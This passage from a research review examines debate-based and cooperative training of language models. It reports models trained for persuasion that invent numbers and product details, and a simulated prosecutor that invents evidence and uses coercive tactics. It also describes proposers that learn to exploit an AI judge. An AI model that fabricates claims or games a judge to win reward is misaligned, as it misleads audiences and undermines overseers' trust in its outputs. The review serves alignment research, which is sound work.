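GPT-4o then checked the sales messages for unfair or deceptive practices. It counted an election or social media message as disinformation if the message contained a number that was not in the source. The table shows the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean that the audience liked the trained model's messages no better than the original model's.

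| Task and model | Win rate against the original | Problem messages before | Problem messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

In one example, the source gave a bombing's death toll as at least 78, and the trained model wrote 80 in its post. In another, the model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material.

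Human readers also preferred the trained model's messages in sales, the only task El and Zou tested with people. Readers chose the trained Llama model's pitch over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%).

The evidence on deception is more mixed than the paper's summary suggests. The summary's 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media is Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79%, while Llama's disinformation on the same task fell. The summary also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes, which was Llama's, with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, which was Qwen's. When El and Zou described the audience by age, sex, education, income and type of area instead of by biography, the trained models still won more often. Misrepresentation in sales rose by 18% on average and populist language in elections by 19%, but disinformation in elections did not change.

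El and Zou report no control model trained on randomly chosen messages, so some of the change may come from fine-tuning itself. Their check for disinformation also misses false statements that contain no numbers and flags correct numbers that the model learned in training.

A later experiment, reported in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger effect without an opposing debater. It used historical trials from London's Old Bailey. The model acted as prosecutor with a fixed list of evidence, and its reward was the increase in a simulated juror's belief that the defendant should be convicted. When that belief started at 10%, 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average gain from 49 to 86 percentage points. The number of invented claims rose from about one per trial to more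 than six.

Honest tactics, such as appeals to logic, were also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief. The reward did not distinguish between honest tactics and making things up, so training could favour whichever was easier to learn. When Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of dishonest or coercive tactic, the trained model used 57% fewer of them after 200 steps, but its persuasiveness improved by only 27%. The model that set the penalties also counted the tactics, so part of the drop may reflect tactics it no longer detected.

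Experiments with human audiences found a similar pattern. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Additional training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasion also made the models' claims less accurate.

### A rival pitch and a challenge

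The audience in *Moloch's Bargain* reads two competing messages, but neither writer can reply to the other. Both messages promote the same product, so they don't have to disagree about anything. A customer who reads that the watch case is silicone has no reason to doubt it. In a debate, a critic with access to the product description could point out that silicone isn't mentioned there, and would earn reward for doing so.

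A critic can remove the incentive to lie without catching every lie. Suppose a plain pitch wins 50% of the time and one with an invented detail wins 56%, but only 20% if a critic exposes the invention. If the critic exposes it with probability q, the dishonest pitch wins with probability 0.56 − 0.36q, which falls below 50% once q is above one in six. With no critic, q is close to zero, so the dishonest pitch wins more often than the plain one. This calculation assumes that the critic doesn't hurt plain pitches. If its false objections also drove customers away from honest sellers, it would have to catch more lies to have the same effect.

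DeepMind's mathematics experiments support this distinction. The proposer learned to exploit a judge that compared two solutions without rebuttals even faster than a judge that read a single solution. Two cases without rebuttals helped the NYU judges much more, but those cases defended opposite answers and quoted from the same story.

Wei and colleagues trained their prosecutor to recognise invented evidence. It learned to do this almost perfectly, but it still used dishonest and coercive tactics about as often as before. A critic trained on the reward 1 − r would have an incentive to use that skill to expose evidence invented by another model.

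A critic would do less to limit some of the other changes El and Zou measured. A campaign statement that accuses the "radical progressive left" of an assault on the Constitution contains no number or quotation to check, and an opponent might do better to answer with its own slogan. Nobody has trained the same model with and without a critic on the same task. El and Zou have released their simulated markets, so researchers could try this by giving a second model the product description and rewarding it whenever a customer rejects the pitch.

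## Training debate teams to cooperate

Researchers can also train a critic to help the proposer. In ACC-Collab (Estornell et al., 2024, revised 2025), one model answers a question, another comments on the answer, and both receive a reward when the final answer is correct. There is no judge to persuade, and neither model can gain by making the other lose.

A conversation lasts five rounds. The proposer (called the actor in the paper) answers, and the cooperative critic gives feedback. The proposer then reads the question, its previous answer and the feedback, and answers again. Only its fifth answer counts. The two models have separate weights, and the finished system uses both.

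### One reward for both models

The difference from adversarial debate is easiest to see in what each method maximises:

ACC-Collab: max over θₚ, max over θ꜀ of E[1(ζ(z) = y)]

Adversarial debate: max over θₚ, min over θ꜀ of E[r(x, s, c)]

In these formulas:

- θₚ and θ꜀ are the weights of the proposer and the critic.
- x is a question and y is its correct answer.
- z is the proposer's last response, and ζ extracts the answer from it, such as "blue" from "The sky is blue".
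- 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false.
- s is a solution, c is a critique, and r is the share of the judge's votes that the proposer wins.
- E is the average over questions and over the random variation in what the models write.

The second formula restates the rewards r and 1 − r as a single objective. It slightly idealises the runs by Kenton and colleagues, where both roles shared one set of weights. The correct answer y appears only in the first formula.

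In ACC-Collab, the critic's best feedback depends on how the proposer reacts to it, and the proposer's best reaction depends on how good the feedback is. Estornell and colleagues therefore train the critic while holding the proposer fixed, then train the proposer while holding the critic fixed. They found that one pass through both steps was usually enough.

Training the models in turns is easier when they share a goal. If each step works as intended, it raises their shared score, so the models cannot cycle between strategies as two opponents can. They can still get stuck. The critic can't learn which feedback helps if the proposer ignores it, and the proposer won't learn to use feedback if none of it is useful.

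### Scoring an unfinished conversation

Only the last answer is right or wrong, but training has to score every response that led to it. Estornell and colleagues define the value of a response as the probability that the conversation will end in the correct answer if it continues from there:

V(zₜ) = P(final answer is y | x, zₜ)

Here zₜ is a response by either model in round t. To estimate V, the researchers simulate one more round several times and average the accuracy. If the proposer reads a critique and then answers correctly in four of ten simulations, the critique's estimated value is 0.4.

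A model that rarely solves a problem produces few good responses to learn from. The researchers address this with guided conversations. In each round, they collect the models' natural responses, then prompt the models again to support a target answer, which is correct in one version and wrong in the other.

Suppose the natural critique has a value of 0.4, the critique guided towards the correct answer 0.8, and the one guided away from it 0.3. With a threshold of 0.2, the researchers keep only the pair made up of the natural critique and the better one guided towards the correct answer. The drop from 0.4 to 0.3 is below the threshold. On an easier question, the natural critique might have a value of 0.9 and the one guided away from the correct answer 0.4. The researchers then keep that pair with the natural critique as the better one, which teaches the critic what to avoid.

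The researchers train on these pairs with standard DPO, which ignores how much the two responses differ in value, and add the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the better response.

During this update, the prompt contains the question and the earlier responses but not the target answer. The model therefore learns to write without the hint what it previously wrote with the hint. This method produces good examples efficiently, but a critic that has been told the answer can correct a mistake it would never have found otherwise. Training on such text may teach the critic to sound sure of its corrections as well as to find mistakes. One trained critic wrote as if it already knew the answer, offering reasons "why the correct answer is still (C) illusory correlation".

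### The same critique under both rewards

Suppose a critic writes that a solution to the problem of the nine letters "ignores the case where letter 9 has already been typed". This is true of the solution that gives the tempting wrong answer, 128, and false of the one that gives the correct answer, 704.

The adversarial reward depends on how the judge votes. Suppose the correct answer, 704, wins seven of eight votes if the critic agrees with it and five if the critic objects, while the wrong answer, 128, wins six if the critic agrees and two if the critic objects. The cooperative reward depends on what the proposer writes next. Suppose a proposer that starts from 704 always keeps it if the critic agrees, but abandons it in three of ten simulations if the critic objects. Starting from 128, the proposer reaches 704 in one of ten simulations if the critic agrees and in six of ten if the critic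 objects.

| Solution | Adversarial reward for agreeing | Adversarial reward for objecting | Cooperative reward for agreeing | Cooperative reward for objecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 704 (correct) | 0.125 | 0.375 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 128 (wrong) | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

When the solution is wrong, both rewards favour objecting. When it is correct, the adversarial critic still gains 0.25 by objecting, but the cooperative critic loses 0.3, so cooperative training removes the incentive for false objections.

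The cooperative reward also has flaws. It does not penalize the critic for a false objection that the proposer ignores, or reward it for a true one that the proposer cannot act on. The critic could also earn a high reward by stating the right answer, which would make it a second solver whose advice the proposer learns to follow. Most importantly, someone has to know that the answer is 704 to calculate the last two columns.

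A developer without an answer key could instead reward both models with the judge's vote share. The critic would then gain by helping the proposer look right. If the judge was likely to accept 128, neither model would gain by mentioning letter 9. The reward would have the same weakness as ordinary RLAIF, except that two models would be working to win the judge's vote.

### Where the team gained and lost accuracy

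Estornell and colleagues tested teams built from Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and Gemma 2 (2 billion). These are small models by 2026 standards, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage, MMLU has multiple-choice questions in many subjects, and BBH has varied reasoning tasks. DebateGPT, one of the baselines, fine-tunes a single model on answers produced by debates. The table gives accuracy after five rounds.

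| Model and test | Untrained discussion | DebateTune | DebateGPT | ACC-Collab, one pass | ACC-Collab, two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, BoolQ | 81.1% | 77.5% | 81.5% | 88.7% | 89.4% |
| Mistral, BBH | 46.2% | 45.6% | 48.0% | 51.9% | 60.1% |
| Llama 3, MMLU | 63.5% | 63.0% | 65.4% | 64.4% | 68.3% |
| Gemma 2, BBH | 44.9% | 44.7% | 49.1% | 51.3% | 47.5% |
| Gemma 2, MMLU | 57.8% | 57.8% | 58.2% | 51.0% | 55.5% |

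Across three models and five tests, one pass of training beat every baseline in 13 of 15 cases, although some of the margins were tiny. The clearest failure was Gemma 2 on MMLU, where the trained team scored almost 7 points lower than a team that discussed without training. A second pass lowered accuracy in six of the 15 cases, so the researchers recommend using held-out questions to decide whether to continue training.

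To find out which model produced the gains, the researchers paired each trained model with an untrained partner. On BoolQ with Llama 3, the trained proposer reached 86.7% with an untrained critic, and the trained critic reached 83.4% with an untrained proposer. Most of the gain therefore came from the proposer. The trained proposer's first answer, written before any feedback, was also better there than the baselines' first answers, so some of the improvement came from better question answering and had little to do with cooperation. The loss on MMLU with Gemma 2 also came mostly from the proposer, which scored 51.9% with an untrained critic.

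The critic changed more visibly. Before training, it tended to agree with whatever it read. In one conversation, the proposer concluded from a passage that people from other states cannot bring a handgun into New York. The untrained critic called this mostly correct and advised checking local laws. The trained critic objected that, under the rules in the passage, people may transport a gun through the state, which means bringing it in. Estornell and colleagues found that trained critics generally disagreed more and gave more detail. The critic became less agreeable because the team was rewarded for reaching the right answer, and agreeing with a wrong answer rarely helps correct it.

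The new disagreements were not always well argued. In a conversation about hurricanes, the trained critic rightly disputed the proposer's answer but cited a season that began in January, which the proposer had already cited for its own side. In another, the critic agreed with a wrong answer and explained why two of the other options were also wrong.

The reward depends only on the final answer, so it does not discourage bad arguments that happen to lead to the correct one. The researchers had GPT-4o assess the reasoning in 500 conversations that ended correctly. Training usually improved the reasoning or left it about the same. On BBH, the share of correct steps rose from 53.8% to 81.8% for Mistral after one pass but fell from 61.0% to 51.9% for Llama 3 after two passes.

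### Why DebateTune is not a test of competition

ACC-Collab scored 11 points higher than DebateTune on BoolQ, but this does not establish that cooperation works better than competition. DebateTune only trains a model to keep to the side a user requests, and does not reward it for answering correctly or winning debates. The method also does not consistently lower scores, since with Mistral it scored 3 points higher than untrained discussion on BoolQ.

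ACC-Collab also used the correct answers in training, both to guide the conversations and to score them, while DeepMind's adversarial runs trained without them. A method that learns from correct answers should outperform one that doesn't, whether its models cooperate or compete.

Nobody has reported a fair comparison, which would start both methods from the same model, use the same questions, and either give both the answers or withhold them from both. If the answers are available, the method to beat is RLVR, which Estornell and colleagues did not include. Their supervised fine-tuning baseline reached 79.8% on BoolQ with Llama 3, so ordinary fine-tuning does not explain the gain there, but RLVR on the same answers might have closed much of the gap.

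### Learning to weigh a second solution

Newer work starts from RLVR and adds practice in discussion. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning, in which a model first writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem and earns +1 for each correct answer and −1 for each wrong one. The training program then shows the model two of these solutions, presenting one as its own previous answer and the other as another agent's. The model has to identify where they conflict, find the errors and give a final answer, which again earns +1 or −1. Both stages update the same weights.

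The best results came from pairing a solution that gave the most common answer with one that gave the second most common, in random order. The order matters because the most common answer is usually more likely to be correct. If it always came first, the model could learn to pick the first solution without reading either.

In the main test, five copies of a model solved a problem, read one another's solutions and answered again. The table shows the average accuracy of their majority vote on four sets of competition problems, before and after the exchange.

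| Model | RLVR only, before and after | With self-debate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8% and 33.6% | 34.1% and 35.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.8% and 52.9% | 54.2% and 57.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.2% and 53.6% | 56.7% and 61.6% |

Debating one another gave almost no benefit to models trained with ordinary RLVR, but it raised the scores of models trained with self-debate by up to 4.9 points. Self-debate training also made the models better at solving problems alone. Extra computation does not explain the difference, because a Qwen3-4B model with 125 steps of self-debate training scored 55.8% after debate, compared with 52.9% for one with 200 steps of RLVR. Two of the four problem sets are very small, so the exact figures are uncertain.

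Liu and colleagues explain the result with a model of how an agent's belief changes. Suppose an agent has ten units of belief, six of them on the correct answer, so its probability p of answering correctly is 0.6. It reads five answers from agents like itself, of which three are correct on average, and adds one unit of belief to an answer each time it reads it. Nine of its fifteen units are now on the correct answer, so p is still 0.6. On average, reading other agents' answers doesn't change p, because the agent sees correct and wrong answers in the same proportion as its existing belief.

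The agent improves only if it also examines the arguments. Let this private critique add m units of belief, of which b go to the correct answer. The expected change in p is:

(b − mp) / (n + m + k)

Here n is the agent's belief before the exchange and k is the weight of the answers it reads. If m is 2 and the critique adds both units to the correct answer, the change is (2 − 1.2)/(10 + 2 + 5), or about 0.05. A critique that only repeats the agent's existing belief adds 1.2 units to the correct answer, so the change is zero.

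The measurements fit this account. Self-debate training raised the average share of answers that Qwen3-4B changed from wrong to right (from 5.3% to 9.4%) and lowered the share it changed from right to wrong (from 3.3% to 2.2%).

The model also predicts that gains shrink as discussions get longer. As belief accumulates, each new critique matters less, and agents that keep reading the same texts start to make the same mistakes. If the answers of N agents have correlation ρ, a vote among them is worth about as much as a vote among N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent agents. For five agents with a correlation of 0.5, that is about 1.7 independent agents.

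On MATH500, an easier test, Qwen3-4B lost accuracy through discussion even after the new training. In one problem, the agents had to simplify (−k + 4) + (−2 + 3k), which gives 2k + 2. One agent went on to give the coefficient of k, 2, as its answer. Over the next two rounds, other agents switched to that answer, some inventing a question about the coefficient. Before the discussion, wrong answers in this case averaged 7,121 tokens and correct ones 2,227. Liu and colleagues suspect that the long wrong solutions dominated what the agents read. Such switching is called conformity, the typical failure of cooperative discussion, where an agent gives up a correct answer because another agent's wrong one is longer or more confident.

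### Critics that have to beat the first answers

One remedy for conformity is to reward critics for improving on the answers they read. Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MADA-RL*, trained three proposers and three critics from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They distinguish this kind of deliberation from adversarial debate before a judge and say that their agents do not try to persuade one another. Each critic reads the three proposed solutions and writes an answer of its own. Its training signal is:

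A = 2(c − g) + l

Here c is 1 if the critic's answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, g is the share of proposers that were correct, and l is a small bonus or penalty for length. Ignoring length, if all three proposers were wrong, the critic scores 2 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If all three were right, it scores 0 for a correct answer and −2 for a wrong one.

Subtracting g mostly affects how noisy the updates are, though it seems to reward critics for correcting the group. A correct answer is worth 2 more than a wrong one to the same question whatever g is, and the critic cannot affect g. The subtraction therefore does not change which answer scores better or, on average, the direction of the update. Consistent with this, critics trained without the term did almost as well as those trained with it (41.1% against 41.9%, p = 0.095).

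The trained team averaged 41.9% accuracy on five mathematics tests, compared with 39.9% for a team of untrained copies. Pulici and colleagues point out that the trained critics corrected a wrong consensus on 19.6% of questions, the highest rate of any model they tested, while untrained copies in the same role did so on 18.5%. The team generates nearly 34,000 tokens per question, and the researchers have not tested whether a single strong model would do better with as many tokens.

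### Agreement as the reward

Cooperative training can also work without an answer key. In *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE* (Srivastava, Bi and colleagues, 2025), three agents discuss a problem until they agree, for up to five rounds. If they still disagree, a majority vote decides the answer. One model then trains alone on the same problem. It earns 2 points for matching the group's answer, 0.5 for using the right format and up to 0.5 for brevity. The trained model replaces its old version in the group, and the cycle can repeat.

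After one cycle, six models gained an average of 8.92 percentage points on GSM-Plus, a harder version of a school mathematics test. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, rose from 42.0% to 55.9%, slightly above the 53.3% its group reached through discussion. Many of the group's answers in training were presumably wrong too, but the model could still learn from them if its correct solutions tended to match while its mistakes varied.

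However, a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the original school mathematics test fell from 90.7% to 88.3%, and a second cycle improved results only slightly or made them worse.

When a group makes the same mistake every time, this reward reinforces it, and no opponent has a reason to object. The quality of the discussion therefore matters a lot. With the usual prompt, agents often dropped a correct answer and copied a confident wrong one. Srivastava and colleagues wrote a prompt that requires each agent to say why its own answer might be wrong, name a flaw in two other solutions, and add a new step of reasoning before changing its answer. On GSM-Plus, this cut the rate of unreasoned switches to a wrong answer from 0.28 to 0.13.

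### A cooperative team that practises with an adversary

A shared reward can also let one member of a team do all the work. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this free-riding and illustrates it with a simple game. Two players each earn 1 if at least one of them works, but a player who works loses 0.4. If the partner is sure to work, a player earns 1 by staying idle and only 0.6 by working. If the partner works with probability q, staying idle earns q on average, so working earns more when q is below 0.6. In a discussion between models, a model free-rides by copying its partner's answer, which works well until it is paired with a worse partner.

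Their remedy is to train each agent with an adversary in its partner's place. The agent with weights θ and the adversary with weights φ play for:

max over θ, min over φ of u(θ, φ) + (1/τ) KL(φ, θ′)

Here u is the agent's reward for solving the task, and θ′ is the real partner. The KL divergence measures how differently the adversary behaves from that partner, and τ controls how strongly the objective penalizes the difference. When τ is close to zero, the adversary must act almost exactly like the partner, and the training is ordinary cooperation. As τ grows, the adversary becomes free to do as much damage as it can, and the objective approaches the max-min form of adversarial debate. At intermediate values, the agent practises with a plausible but unhelpful partner and can no longer rely on copying.

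In a small experiment by Qu and colleagues, two language models discussed school mathematics problems over three rounds. The researchers then paired trained models of different sizes that had not trained together, and counted a problem as solved only if both gave the correct answer. Training with an adversary raised the share of problems solved in all six pairings. The largest gain was from 71.1% to 84.8%, for models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and the smallest was from 60.5% to 62.2%.

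These agents also had to judge when to trust a partner. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, solved 40.5% of the problems when paired with an untrained Llama model. When it was paired with the trained 4-billion-parameter model, both partners were right 87.3% of the time, so the small model must often have adopted its partner's correct answer. With both kinds of partner, adversarial practice worked better than ordinary cooperative training. During training, it made the final answers slightly less accurate, as expected when a partner is trying to mislead.

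Unlike the critic in adversarial debate, the adversary in this method tries to influence the agent's next answer, and rewards are based on an answer key. An invented objection therefore earns the adversary nothing unless it misleads the agent. This gives Qu and colleagues some of the benefit of an opponent without a judge that either side could exploit, but only for tasks with known answers.

### Competitive and cooperative training compared

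Cooperative training works best when correct answers are available, while adversarial debate is meant to do without them.

| | Adversarial debate training | Cooperative training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The proposer earns the judge's vote share r, and the critic earns 1 − r. | Models earn reward for correct answers or, in the method of Srivastava and colleagues, for matching the group's answer. |
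| Need for labels | None for training; researchers use them to measure progress. | Usually essential; group agreement can replace them but may reinforce shared mistakes. |
| Role of disagreement | The critic gains by objecting to right and wrong answers alike, and the judge has to tell good objections from bad ones. | Disagreement pays only if it leads to a better answer. |
| Typical failure | Judge exploitation: a model learns what wins votes regardless of the truth. | Conformity: agents adopt a wrong answer because it is longer, more confident or more common. |
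| What is deployed | Usually the proposer alone. | The proposer and critic together for Estornell and colleagues, six agents for Pulici and colleagues, and one model, alone or with copies of itself, for Liu and colleagues. |
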